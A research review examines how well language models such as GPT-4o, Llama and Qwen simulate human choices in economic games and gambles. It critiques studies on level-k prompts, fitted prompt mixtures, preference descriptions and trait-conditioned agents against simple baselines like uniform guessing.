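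On the six preference questions, newer and larger models gave humanlike answers more often. Claude 2 gave one, Claude 3 Haiku three and the larger Claude 3 Opus four. On the ten belief questions, newer and larger models were correct more often. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two correctly, Gemini 1.5 Flash five and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten. The pattern also held in two tasks closer to finance. When forecasting a series of numbers, the larger models estimated more accurately how strongly past values carried over into future ones. When investing based on price charts, they were more easily swayed by visually striking movements, as people are.

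This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that larger models chose more rationally between gambles, which is also a matter of preference. One possible reason is that several of Bini and colleagues' questions come straight from famous papers such as Kahneman and Tversky's. A large model may know how most people answer those questions, whereas few of the gambles in choices13k can be familiar to it. Bini and colleagues also count an answer as human-like if it matches the majority of people, so a model that always gives the majority answer passes, even though people in real groups disagree with each other.

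### A closer match in cooperation games

The best evidence that a model can reproduce human play without a persona comes from *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025), which simulated 121 two-player games that more than 500 visitors to a Barcelona games festival had played in 2014. Each player cooperates or defects. Two cooperators get 10 points each, and two defectors get 5 each. If only one player cooperates, the cooperator gets S points and the defector gets T. Across the games, S ranges from 0 to 10 and T from 5 to 15. Depending on S and T, the game can be one in which cooperating always scores higher, or a prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting always scores higher even though both players would do better if both cooperated.

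Three small open models played differently from one another. Across the 121 games, Llama-3.1-8B's cooperation rates had a correlation of 0.89 with human rates, compared with 0.78 for Nash equilibrium predictions. Qwen2.5-7B's rates correlated more closely with the equilibrium (0.93) than with human rates (0.79). Mistral-7B matched neither people nor the equilibrium, and cooperated in 72 percent of its games, compared with 48 percent for people and 40 percent for Llama.

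When Llama had to answer with a single letter, its choices looked almost random. Cera Palatsi and colleagues repeatedly rewrote the instructions, for instance to stop the models from trying to beat the other player in every game. They then had Llama reason through set steps, and used Qwen to discard answers with errors in arithmetic or logic. Llama's choices closely resembled people's only after this last filter, and the researchers did not remove illogical choices from the festival participants' data.

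Reasoning made Llama more humanlike here, although it had made the models in Liu and colleagues' tests more rational. Llama 3 8B, an earlier version of the same small model, was the least rational of those models after reasoning. A small model's imperfect reasoning may happen to resemble that of people, in which case larger models might not show the same resemblance.

The 0.89 compares average cooperation in each game, and a model can match those averages without reproducing the mix of people behind them. The researchers who ran the festival experiment sorted the players into five types. For example, 30 percent mainly wanted to come out ahead of their opponent, and 17 percent always cooperated. Cera Palatsi and colleagues also generated predictions for 320 new games and registered them in advance, so that experiments with people can test whether Llama or the equilibrium predicts better.

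### Why the answers differ from human ones

Liu and colleagues suggest that this is partly because training text has been edited. Editors remove mistakes and faulty logic from books and articles, so a model may learn from text in which people look more sensible than they are. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, and it can't be complete. GPT-4o's predictions correlated 0.28 with expected value when it answered directly and 0.94 when it reasoned first, even though its training text was the same in both cases.

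Another possible cause is preference training, in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model to produce answers people prefer. Liu and colleagues suggest that raters may reward what they expect from a model, which would move it towards human expectations and away from human behaviour. Gao and colleagues attribute misplaced fairness to preference training, but Bini and colleagues conjecture that it makes models more human-like on preference questions. Explaining both results requires a direct test. In a partial one, Ge and colleagues examined open models after successive stages of training and found no systematic effect of preference training on choices between gambles.

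Training for reasoning is a better-supported explanation. Ge and colleagues compared versions of the same open models, from the Qwen and Olmo families, with and without this training, and the reasoning versions were consistently closer to expected value. The difference may arise when developers train a model on worked examples, rather than in the later stage that rewards correct answers. Liu and colleagues' comparison of direct and step-by-step answers also supports this explanation, since it changed only the prompt. But the explanation covers only the excess of rationality in gambles. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 are both reasoning models, yet one offered 45 percent in the ultimatum game and the other offered 4 percent. These comparisons also don't establish how models released during 2026 behave, since the newest models tested date from late 2025.

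Memorised experiments can make a model look human when it is only repeating what it has read. Gao and colleagues asked each of their models 100 times to reproduce the instructions of the beauty contest and of the 11–20 game. The models were right in 75 to 100 percent of attempts for the beauty contest, but the best of them managed only 2.9 percent for the 11–20 game. The models that did well in the famous game in earlier studies thus did badly in the obscure one, although both measure the same kind of reasoning. Knowing a game's rules does not prove that a model copied its answer, but other findings support the suspicion. In Kader and Lee's beauty contest, nearly all signs of reasoning disappeared when the target was four thirds of the average, which meant reasoning upwards to 100. They suspect that the models had mostly read about versions that lead down to zero. Cera Palatsi and colleagues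 removed words such as "cooperate" and "opponent" from their prompts because these led the models to recite textbook games. DeepSeek-R1, while working out an ultimatum offer, wrote that it remembered "from studies" that people reject low ones.

A convincing test therefore needs a task that cannot have appeared in the model's training data, such as Manning and Horton's 1,500 new games or the altered gambles of Ge and colleagues. The 11–20 game was suitable in early 2024, but it is less so now because every paper on how models play it adds the game's rules and human results to the text that later models train on.

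## Level-k reasoning written into the prompt

If a language model reasons too few steps ahead, one remedy is to specify the number of steps in the prompt. Manning and Horton did this with GPT-4o, the model that chose 19 in 87 percent of its runs of the 11–20 game. They wrote ten prompts, most based on level-k theory, sampled the model's answers to each, and solved for the mixture of prompts that best matched the students' choices. They checked this mixture on two variants of the game, then used it to predict how new people would play new games. On average, the mixture predicted people's choices much better than the baseline agent did, but the baseline was so poor that any method with more varied answers would have achieved much of the improvement.

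### Fitting a mixture of prompts

Each prompt told the model that it was a human with the usual biases and heuristics. All but one explained that a k-level thinker thinks k steps ahead, and that a 0-level thinker takes the largest guaranteed amount. The rest of each prompt assigned a way of thinking. The table lists these ways of thinking with their fitted weights.

| Assigned way of thinking | Weight |
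|---|---|
| Varies between levels 1, 2 and 3 | 0.469 |
| Varies between levels 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 0.339 |
| Picks at random among the lower numbers, as the best way to win | 0.114 |
| Generally a 0-level thinker | 0.065 |
| Varies between levels 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 0.013 |
| Four other ranges of levels, and "Homo Economicus" | 0 |

GPT-4o answered each prompt 100 times, in two stages. It first reasoned about a few possible settings, considering its assigned personality and how others might respond. A second prompt then repeated those thoughts and asked for an amount. The 100 answers give a distribution P̂_θ for each prompt θ. If P is the students' distribution and w_θ is the share of agents that receive prompt θ, the fitting problem is

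minimise d(P, Σ w_θ P̂_θ) over the weights w, with Σ w_θ = 1 and every w_θ ≥ 0

Here d is a distance between distributions. In this case it was the absolute difference between the two cumulative curves.

The fitting changes how many agents receive each prompt, but never how the model answers a prompt. Suppose one prompt produced 17 and 18 equally often and another always produced 20. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would then put 45 percent on 17, 45 percent on 18 and 10 percent on 20, and no weights at all could produce a 19. (Manning and Horton also describe a second method, which tunes numbers inside a prompt, and apply it to games about sharing money.)

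With the weights fixed, Manning and Horton created 1,000 agents. The KL divergence from the students' choices was 0.3 for these agents and 2.7 for the baseline agent. Choosing uniformly at random among the ten options scores 0.54 on the same data, so replacing GPT-4o with random choice would have achieved 2.16 of the 2.4 points of improvement.

### Two variants and four new games

The same 1,000 agents then played the costless and cycle versions of the game, whose human results were not used in the fitting. The baseline agent still overwhelmingly chose 19 in both. The level-k agents lowered the KL divergence from 0.93 to 0.15 in the costless version and from 0.95 to 0.28 in the cycle version.

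These results are better evidence than the fit to the original game, because here the agents clearly beat the die. Since 40 percent of students chose 19 in the costless version and 47 percent in the cycle version, a die would have scored at least 0.31 and 0.45, respectively. The agents therefore both spread their answers and changed them in roughly the right direction when the rules changed.

Manning and Horton next wrote four new games and recruited 1,000 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. A check removed 45 of them, and the remaining 955 each played one game. Three of the games copied the original, costless and cycle versions, but with numbers from 1 to 10 and a bonus of 10 points. The fourth allowed only numbers from 1 to 7. Manning and Horton registered the design in advance and ran all the agents before collecting any human choices.

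The level-k agents' KL divergence was between 53 and 73 percent lower than the baseline agent's in these games. They came closest to people in the 1–7 game, with a divergence of 0.16. On Wasserstein distance, however, the baseline agent did slightly better in the costless game.

The people on Prolific played differently from the students in Tel Aviv. In the basic 1–10 game their choices were more evenly spread, and the most common was 8, while the students' most common choice was 17, which corresponds to 7. In the costless game the most common choice on Prolific was 10. The students' choices, shifted down by ten, can serve as a prediction that needs no language model and is a harder baseline to beat. The level-k agents beat it in the basic and cycle games but not in the costless one. So the agents were sometimes a better guide to a new group of people than human data from a nearly identical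 game.

### What the control prompts show

To test whether the theory mattered, Manning and Horton repeated the fitting with three sets of prompts unrelated to strategic reasoning. The first set named 20 historical figures, and the second named the 16 Myers–Briggs personality types, a popular classification with little scientific support. The third contained ten prompts of the form "You always pick N", one for each number from 11 to 20.

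| Candidate prompts | Result of the fitting | KL divergence, original game |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline agent) | | 2.7 |
| Myers–Briggs types | all weight on ENFP | 2.36 |
| Historical figures | Julius Caesar 0.891, Confucius 0.109 | 2.16 |
| Level-k prompts | as above | 0.3 |
| "You always pick N" | weights equal to the students' frequencies | 0 |

The historical figures and personality types underfit, meaning they could not match even the data used for fitting. A mixture can contain only answers that some prompt produces. If GPT-4o mostly asks for 19 whether it is playing Caesar or Marie Curie, no weighting of those prompts can reproduce the students' 17s and 18s.

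The "always pick N" prompts overfit. Ten prompts that each produce one number can reproduce any distribution over ten numbers, so the fitting simply copied the students' frequencies, with 0.324 on 17 and 0.296 on 18. Like the instruction to offer between $6 and $9, these prompts fail only when the game changes. (On how badly the controls failed the two variants, the paper is inconsistent. One passage has all three sets doing worse than the baseline agent in both, another only that each set failed to improve on it in at least one.)

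Each control set did no better than the baseline agent in at least two of the four new games. This was unavoidable for the "always pick N" agents, because their instructions named numbers from 11 to 20 and the new games only went up to 10 or 7. Shifting the students' choices down by ten gives a fairer version of this control, which was much harder to beat.

The controls support the general claims that candidate prompts must affect the choice in question and that the test has to change the game. The controls don't show that the prompts had to come from level-k theory, because no control set both produced varied answers and let the model respond to the rules. A prompt such as "you like a gamble when little is at stake" might do both without mentioning levels.

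### The test on 1,490 unseen games

For the largest test, Manning and Horton turned the 11–20 game into a family of games by varying six features: the lowest number allowed, the highest number allowed, the size of the bonus, the rule for earning it, a gap used in some of those rules, and the rule for guaranteed points. In one game, players pick a number from 5 to 14 and receive that number minus two, and both get 10 extra points if their numbers differ by exactly 6. In some games both players can earn the bonus together, and in others only one can.

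The family contains 883,320 games. Manning and Horton sampled 1,500 and assigned about three people to each. After exclusions, 4,249 people and 1,490 games remained. The level-k agents used the weights fitted months earlier to the original game. In each game, 100 level-k agents and 100 copies of the baseline agent played.

With so few people in each game, Manning and Horton compared the models by likelihood ratio. For a game x, the score is

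Λ(x) = average over people of [log P̂(choice) under the level-k agents − log P̂(choice) under the benchmark]

Averaging Λ over all games and undoing the logarithm gives the likelihood ratio. Each game's score is noisy, but the noise largely averages out over almost 1,500 randomly drawn games. The benchmarks were the baseline agent, the cognitive hierarchy with τ = 1.5, a Nash equilibrium for each game, and uniform guessing, which gives every allowed number the same probability. Where a game had several equilibria, a standard selection procedure picked one.

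| Benchmark | Likelihood ratio in favour of the level-k agents | Games in which they predicted better (%) | Benchmark's own ratio to uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline agent | 1.54 | 71.5 | 0.79 |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 1.48 | 64.0 | 0.82 |
| Nash equilibrium | 1.38 | 62.2 | 0.88 |
| Uniform guessing | 1.22 | 64.3 | 1 |

The last column can be calculated from the second. The average log ratio in favour of the level-k agents was 0.429 against the baseline agent and 0.198 against uniform guessing. Because the games are the same, subtracting the second figure from the first gives the advantage of uniform guessing over the baseline agent, which is 0.231, or a ratio of 1.26 (the inverse of 0.79). By the same subtraction, uniform guessing beat the cognitive hierarchy by 1.22 and the Nash equilibrium by 1.13.

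Uniform guessing, which gives every number an equal chance, did better on average than any of the other three benchmarks. Beating those three therefore shows little, and the best single measure of how well the level-k agents predict choices is their ratio of 1.22 to uniform guessing. In a game with ten options, uniform guessing gives each person's choice a probability of 10 percent, and a ratio of 1.22 raises that to about 12 percent. The improvement is small but statistically significant, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 1.18 to 1.26.

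These averages come from a somewhat different mix of games than Manning and Horton intended. They meant to give all 883,320 games an equal chance of being drawn, but a mistake in removing duplicates made the sample nearly even across the eleven bonus rules instead. Four rules that account for about 70 percent of the games made up only about 40 percent of the sample. Manning and Horton call the deviation small. It probably affects the size of the level-k agents' advantage more than its direction, because these agents did not do significantly worse than any benchmark under any rule. They did significantly better than uniform guessing under seven of the eleven.

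### The terms of the comparison

Manning and Horton added the cognitive hierarchy as a benchmark after readers of the first version suggested it, and it was the only comparison they had not preregistered. The abstract of that version, *General Agents* (2025), lists only equilibria and out-of-the-box agents as benchmarks. The 2026 abstract lists the hierarchy first, in a sentence that begins "In preregistered experiments".

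The hierarchy also made less use of data than the level-k agents did. Manning and Horton had no human choices from the new games from which to estimate τ, so they set it to 1.5, the value that Camerer and colleagues recommend for unstudied games. But they had fitted the level-k agents to the students' choices in the original game, and Arad and Rubinstein had estimated a τ of 2.36 from those same choices. That value was the natural one to use and would have made the comparison more equal, though it might not have predicted the new games any better.

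Another decision concerns the 20 percent of random play that Manning and Horton mixed into the equilibrium predictions. They added the same amount to every other model except the hierarchy, which already has about 22 percent of players choosing at random. They also reported results for other amounts, which give these likelihood ratios in favour of the level-k agents:

| Random play mixed in | Against baseline agent | Against cognitive hierarchy | Against Nash equilibrium | Against uniform guessing |
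|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 1.95 | 1.35 | 2.52 | 1.11 |
| 10 percent | 1.74 | 1.42 | 1.85 | 1.17 |
| 20 percent | 1.54 | 1.48 | 1.38 | 1.22 |
| 30 percent | 1.41 | 1.51 | 1.18 | 1.24 |

The level-k agents predict best at every noise level, but their lead over equilibrium falls from 2.52 to 1.18 as the noise increases. At 30 percent noise, equilibrium also overtakes uniform guessing, by a ratio of about 1.05. Adding noise also improves the level-k agents' predictions, so they too were overconfident.

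The description of level 0 came from the original game. Taking the largest guaranteed amount is a natural starting point when players choose an amount from 11 to 20 shekels, but less so when both players earn a bonus by choosing the lowest number. Manning and Horton acknowledge this problem and leave the ordinary level-k model out of the benchmarks because of it, since they know of no mechanical rule that assigns levels reliably across such different games.

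Yet their prompts contain such a rule, and a computer can follow it without a language model. In the game with numbers from 5 to 14, a level-0 player chooses 14, which guarantees 12 points. A level-1 player expects 14 and chooses 8, which differs from it by 6 and so earns 6 + 10 = 16 points. A level-2 player expects 8 and chooses 14, for 12 + 10 = 22 points, and a level-3 player returns to 8. Combined with the fitted weights, this calculation would predict play in almost every game in the family. None of the published benchmarks shows what GPT-4o adds to the theory in its prompt, but comparing these predictions with the agents would.

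The level-k agents may also have had more opportunity to reason before answering. Manning and Horton describe the two-stage reasoning only for the agents with assigned personalities. They say the baseline agent received no additional instructions, and they don't mention it reasoning first. Reasoning alone can greatly change a model's choices, as it did in Liu and colleagues' gambles.

Reasoning alone probably does not explain the gain in the original game. Manning and Horton applied the "exact same selection procedure" to the control prompts, which suggests that the agents prompted with Caesar and the personality types also reasoned in two stages, yet these agents hardly improved on the baseline agent. The test on 1,490 games did not include the controls, so reasoning alone might still explain the gain there.

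### How much is theory and how much is spread

A model can raise its likelihood score by predicting more accurately which choices are common or by making less confident predictions. Manning and Horton's accuracy figures, calculated without added random play, help distinguish these effects.

| Model | People who chose its most likely number (%) | People who chose one of its top three (%) | People who chose a number it considered possible (%) |
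|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 30.4 | 49.6 | 46.4 |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 28.5 | 49.5 | 100 |
| Level-k agents | 24.3 | 52.9 | 94.3 |
| Baseline agent | 16.8 | 39.1 | 81.9 |

A blind guess would be right about 9 percent of the time, so both formal theories were well above chance. Both were also better than the level-k agents at naming the most popular number, but they scored worse on likelihood because their predictions were overconfident. Before random play was added, equilibrium assigned zero probability to more than half of the choices people made.

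A rough calculation shows how much this overconfidence hurt the equilibrium's predictions. Suppose a forecaster gave a probability of 30 percent to the equilibrium's most likely number in each game and divided the other 70 percent evenly among the rest. If each game has one such number, this forecaster would beat uniform guessing by a ratio of about 1.2, roughly the same as the level-k agents. The comparison favors the forecaster, because the 30 percent comes from the choices being predicted, whereas the agents' weights came from another game. Still, it suggests that the agents' advantage over equilibrium comes mainly from better-judged uncertainty.

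Uniform guessing would have achieved a little over half of the level-k agents' advantage over the baseline agent (0.231 of 0.429 on the logarithmic scale). But the level-k agents also named the most popular number more often than the baseline agent did (24.3 percent of the time against 16.8), which extra randomness could not have produced. This improvement may come from the theory, from reasoning before answering, or from both.

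The prompts only partly follow level-k theory. The theory assumes that each person reasons at one level, yet none of the ten prompts describes someone who always reasons at level 1, 2 or 3. Most describe a person who "varies" between levels, which is partly an instruction to give varied answers. The prompt about picking randomly among the lower numbers, which has 11 percent of the weight, does not come from the theory, though it fits the students who said they had guessed. Manning and Horton suggest that when a theory-based prompt matches people across many settings, this may be evidence for the theory, but the evidence is weak when the prompts also contain instructions from outside the theory.

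A simulation can also match the spread of human choices for reasons unrelated to human reasoning. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested 360 combinations of settings for Qwen 2.5, a family of open models, without writing level-k into the prompt. Larger models and higher temperatures gave a wider spread of opening moves in a game where players contribute to a common fund. Teo concludes that these settings recover some of the human spread but not the strategic process behind it. Raising the baseline agent's temperature and using a prompt that only asks for varied but sensible answers would therefore be easy and informative controls for Manning and Horton's result.

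### Newer models and other descriptions

The fitted weights are specific to GPT-4o, because every P̂_θ in the formula is a distribution of that model's answers. To use another model, a researcher would have to sample answers to the prompts and fit the weights again. The direction of the correction may also change. In the 11–20 game, the prompts had to make GPT-4o think further ahead. But Teo cites a 2025 study by Alekseenko and colleagues in which leading models guessed about 18 in beauty contests where people guessed 37, so prompts for those models would have to make them think less far ahead.

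That may be difficult. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) compared the payoffs that people and several GPT models expected in 121 games, and GPT-5 had trouble giving human-like estimates that fell short of optimal play. *K-Level Reasoning* (2025), which *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) cites, prompts a model to form beliefs about its opponents' beliefs, but does so to improve the model's strategic reasoning rather than to imitate people.

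The closest thing to a replication uses Manning and Horton's human data with a newer model. In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini read 1,670 human choices from 596 games and rate each on up to seven features, including depth of strategic reasoning. GPT-5-mini then played other games with one of the resulting profiles in its prompt. This test covered 2,502 choices in 884 games. The model's training data ended in May 2024, more than a year before Manning and Horton first posted their study, so it is unlikely to have memorised the results.

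Depth of reasoning is hard to infer from a single choice. In one game, two players each picked a number from 1 to 6 and received that many points, and both earned a small bonus if their numbers were far enough apart. GPT-5-mini rated a person who picked 6 as 9 out of 10 for sensitivity to payoffs, because 6 guaranteed the most points. It gave no rating for depth, since players at several levels of reasoning would have made the same choice.

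Na and colleagues score each simulation on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is the match expected from a second human sample. GPT-5-mini scored 12.2 without a profile and about 46, calculated from their published errors, with profiles that contained only depth of reasoning. Profiles with only payoff sensitivity scored 73.5, and profiles with all seven features did no better, at 70.8. The best of three general-purpose persona collections scored 37.1. Writing reasoning depth into the prompt helped this newer model too, but describing payoff sensitivity raised the score nearly twice as much.

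These scores pool all the games that share a bonus rule. When Na and colleagues compared each simulated choice with human choices in the same game, the model did better with no profile than with the payoff profile or the full one. With the profiles, the model had produced roughly the right overall mix of choices, but often in the wrong games. The scoring may explain part of this reversal, because a single answer near the middle of the range is often closer to a person's choice than an answer drawn from a realistically varied group. Manning and Horton's likelihood ratios also compare models game by game, and on that measure the level-k agents beat the baseline agent. The two studies differ in model, prompts and measure, so they do not settle whether a description of the player helps to predict how people respond to a particular change of rules.

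The benefit also did not extend beyond this family of games. When Na and colleagues used the payoff profiles from the money-request games to simulate groups contributing to a common fund, the score fell to −68, far worse than random play. The same model scored −1 without any profile.

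## Prospect theory and measured preferences written into the prompt

A prompt can describe a person's preferences instead of how far ahead the person thinks. Preferences are the natural thing to describe when the task is choosing between gambles or dividing money, and researchers have described them in three ways. They state a theory of preference in words, write numbers on a scale and tune them until the model's answers match human data, or include scores that real people obtained on tests. All three usually move a model's choices in the intended direction, but controlling how far the choices move is much harder.

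### Preferences described in words

Manning and Horton give a one-sentence version of prospect theory as an example of a theory-based prompt, but they did not test it. It begins "You are risk averse in gains, risk seeking in losses" and includes an instruction to weight very likely and very unlikely outcomes. A model that followed "risk averse in gains" literally would refuse lottery tickets, although prospect theory explains why people buy them. The prompt also doesn't specify whether to overweight or underweight each kind of outcome, and it omits loss aversion.

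Yee and Koh (2026), in *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*, tested six verbal investor profiles on four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The loss-averse investor concentrates on protecting capital and finds losses particularly painful, while the rational one decides by expected value. The models accepted or refused coin flips that risked $100, and Yee and Koh estimated loss aversion from the answers. It averaged 1.12 under the rational profile and 3.00 under the loss-averse one, compared with their human benchmark of 2.25. They class 3.00 as a strong match, which they define as within 20 percent of the benchmark, but it is 33 percent above.

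The six profiles differ in kind rather than in strength, so a researcher who wants a loss aversion of 2.25 must choose between a description that gives too little and one that gives too much. Giving 60 percent of the agents the loss-averse profile and 40 percent the rational one would produce the right average, but possibly no agent would be near 2.25. The descriptions also worked poorly on another task. Investors tend to sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen, which economists often explain with prospect theory. On Yee and Koh's measure of this habit, people score 1.60, while the rational profile scored 0.06 and the profile meant to produce the habit scored 0.21.

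Smaller models respond to such descriptions too. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave six open models a 13-question risk-tolerance test that financial planners use with clients. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 22.7 ("average") with a neutral prompt, 44.6 ("high") when told to be aggressive and 15.9 ("low") when told to be cautious. Scores changed more for versions trained to follow instructions than for the base versions of the same models. Wang, Li and Chen conclude that prompts adjust risk-taking qualitatively but not quantitatively.

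A persona that says nothing about risk seems to have much less effect. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025), models given personas of different ages and genders chose between a gamble and a series of sure amounts. The fitted values for risk preference and loss aversion did not appear to depend on either trait, although in people they do. Liu and colleagues found a similar result when GPT-4o predicted choices for people of a stated age and sex. Researchers who hope a demographic description will also produce the right risk preferences should therefore check that it does.

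### Numbers tuned to human choices

Manning and Horton's level-k agents came from a fixed list of prompts, with only the share of each prompt adjusted. In what they call the construction method, the numbers inside a prompt change instead. If θ stands for those numbers, P for the human distribution and P̂_θ for the model's answers, the problem is

minimise d(P, P̂_θ) over θ

There is no formula for how GPT-4o's answers depend on the numbers, so a program has to search by trial and error. It tries some values, samples the model's answers, and uses the results to guess which values to try next.

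Manning and Horton applied this to games that Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin published in 2002. In the six training games, one person decides how to divide money with a passive partner. For example, they might choose between keeping 600 and giving 400, or keeping 300 and giving 700. The prompt gave each agent scores from 1 to 10 on concern for efficiency, self-interest and aversion to inequality. It also defined the ends of each scale; for efficiency, "10 means you strongly prioritize maximizing combined payoffs". Three agents, each with its own scores, made up the simulated population.

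The search settled on these values after trying 20 sets of agents, out of a billion possible ones:

| Agent | Efficiency | Self-interest | Inequality aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 10 | 2 |

Agent 3 is clearly selfish. Agent 1 has instructions to care as much as possible about both its own payoff and fairness, and agent 2 has instructions to care about very little. These numbers are settings that happened to make GPT-4o's answers resemble human ones, and a longer search might find different settings that fit equally well. They can't be converted into Fehr and Schmidt's α and β, and they are weak evidence of the preferences of the people in the data.

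As a test, the same three agents played 20 of Charness and Rabin's two-stage games, in which person A either takes a fixed division or lets person B choose between two others. In one game, A can take 700 and leave B 200, or let B choose between 600 each and 200 for A with 700 for B. Among the human players, 56 percent of As took the 700, and 78 percent of Bs chose 600 each. Manning and Horton also wrote eight new three-player games, preregistered the agents' settings, and then had 494 people on Prolific play the games.

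The table gives the average difference between the share of people and the share of agents choosing an option. For comparison, the last column gives the average difference between the human shares and an even split in every game, a prediction that needs no model. This is calculated from the published human choices where available.

| Games | Baseline agent | Tuned agents | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|
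| Six training games | 0.42 | 0.20 | |
| Two-stage games, person A | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Two-stage games, person B | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Eight new three-player games | 0.26 | 0.21 | |

The tuned agents beat the baseline agent everywhere, but the baseline is easy to beat, as it was in the 11–20 game. For person A, simply predicting an even split would have achieved almost all of the improvement. For person B, it would have achieved hardly any, and the tuned agents are clearly better. This difference makes sense because person B only has to decide which division is preferable, which the three traits describe, while person A also has to guess what B will do.

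In the three-player games, the tuned agents improved on the baseline agent by about a fifth. People split fairly evenly in every game except one, in which everybody chose the same option. If the shares in the other seven games were on average within 16 percentage points of one half, predicting an even split would have matched or beaten the tuned agents in these games too.

Manning and Horton repeated the search with three irrelevant traits: fondness for the television comedy *New Girl*, passion for taxidermy, and swimming ability. No combination of numbers for these traits fitted even the six training games better than the baseline agent did. Evidently, numbers in a prompt don't help just by making the prompts differ. But the control does not show that numbers are better than words, because three agents described as selfish, fair-minded and indifferent might have done equally well.

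### Traits measured on real people

Tuning requires human choices from a similar game. Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025), in *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, avoided this requirement by using traits other researchers had already measured. The traits came from Econographics, a survey in which Jonathan Chapman and colleagues had 1,000 Americans make choices for real money and derived 21 indicators for each person, such as altruism, patience, risk aversion, and dislike of having less than others. Kitadai and colleagues gave each of 1,000 agents the scores of one real respondent, along with that person's age, gender, country and result on a short reasoning test. A second version used only six indicators, one for each of the main dimensions Chapman and colleagues had found in the 21.

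The agents played the ultimatum game with 100 coins worth ten cents each. The human data came from Lin and colleagues (2020), whose participants behaved as people usually do in this game. Simulated responders judged 1,000 offers drawn from that study. The table shows the Wasserstein distance between simulated and human choices, in hundredths.

| Model | Role | No traits | 6 traits | 21 traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
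| GPT-4o | Responder | 0.289 | 0.137 | 0.090 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Responder | 0.332 | 0.213 | 0.141 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Responder | 0.227 | 0.082 | 0.172 |
| GPT-4o | Proposer | 1.13 | 0.961 | 0.923 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Proposer | 1.25 | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Proposer | 1.49 | 1.00 | 1.15 |

With 21 traits, GPT-4o's distance from human responders fell by 69 percent, but its distance from human proposers by only 18 percent. Without traits, all three models accepted nearly every offer above 20 coins. With traits, they rejected more of the unfair offers, and acceptance rose gradually with the size of the offer, as it does among people. The traits improved the proposers less. Without them, Gemini offered almost exactly 40 coins every time, and with them its offers clustered just as sharply around 50.

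Fehr and Schmidt's formula shows why responding is easier to condition. In the formula, α measures how much a player dislikes having less than the other. A responder with an α of 1 accepts any offer above a third of the sum, which here means 34 coins or more. Because the responder already knows the offer, their own α determines whether they accept it. The prompt includes "dislike of having less" as one of its 21 indicators.

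A proposer has to start the same calculation from other people's α. Suppose a selfish proposer expects half of all responders to have an α of 1 and the other half to accept anything. An offer of 34 leaves 66 coins for certain, while an offer of 1 leaves 99 coins half the time, or 49.5 on average, so the proposer offers 34. If the proposer expects only a quarter of responders to be so strict, an offer of 1 leaves about 74 coins on average and becomes the better choice, even though the proposer's preferences haven't changed. Of the 21 indicators, only trust comes close to an expectation about others, so the model has to assume the rest. Kitadai and colleagues give a similar explanation, though they did not test it by adding beliefs to the prompt. The weaker result for person A in Manning and Horton's two-stage games also fits this explanation.

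Gemini matched human responders better with six traits than with 21. Kitadai and colleagues suspect that it interprets each trait too literally, so a long list makes it reject too often. If so, the best amount of detail has to be found separately for each model, which requires the human game data that measured traits were supposed to replace.

The people whose traits went into the prompts were not the people who played the ultimatum game, so the comparison can show that the simulated group resembles the human group, but not that an agent given one person's scores would act as that person would. The groups could match even if the model had the wrong individuals rejecting offers. Shuffling the scores, so that each agent received one person's altruism and another's patience, would have shown whether real combinations of traits matter. The agents also ran at temperature 0, so 1,000 different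 prompts were bound to add some of the variety that the baseline lacked.

### Whether a stated value is followed

To test whether a model follows a prompt such as "your loss aversion is 2.25", researchers could state several values in turn, offer a range of gambles at each, estimate loss aversion from the model's choices and compare the estimates with the stated values. No published study seems to have done this with a prompt that gives only the number.

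The closest experiment tested how models pick up human biases. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) showed GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 72B the abstract of one of three scientific reviews and told them to use only that information. The reviews reported average human loss aversion of 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07. The models then accepted or rejected coin flips with a fixed gain of $6 and a loss of between $2 and $10. In a separate experiment, the prompt contained no parameter, only a made-up report of how many people had accepted each flip.

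Yechiam and Tarabeih estimated loss aversion by dividing the $6 prize by the largest loss accepted and by the smallest loss rejected, then averaging the two. This measure is coarse, so someone with a loss aversion of 1.96, who accepts a loss of $3 and rejects one of $4, gets an estimate of 1.75. The second column of the table shows the same calculation for an agent that followed its prompt perfectly. For the made-up reports, it shows the calculation for an agent that chose as the majority did, counting an even split as acceptance.

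| Content of the prompt | Perfect follower | GPT-4o | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract reporting 1.96 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.17 |
| Abstract reporting 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Choices of a loss-averse group | 1.75 | 1.22 to 1.26 | 1.74 |
| Choices of a gain-seeking group | 0.93 | 1.07 | 0.93 to 0.94 |

GPT-4o turned the loss aversion reported in an abstract into choices about as accurately as the measure can detect. Its loss aversion was 1.09 without any abstract, so the shift is large. Qwen barely reacted to the same abstract, but it copied reported choices almost perfectly. Those reports covered the same flips it then had to judge, so it didn't need to work out a preference. Its averages are so close to the majority's that nearly every agent must have given the majority's answer, even for a flip that only 55 percent of the people had rejected. GPT-4o moved much less in response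 to reported choices, so which kind of information works depends on the model.

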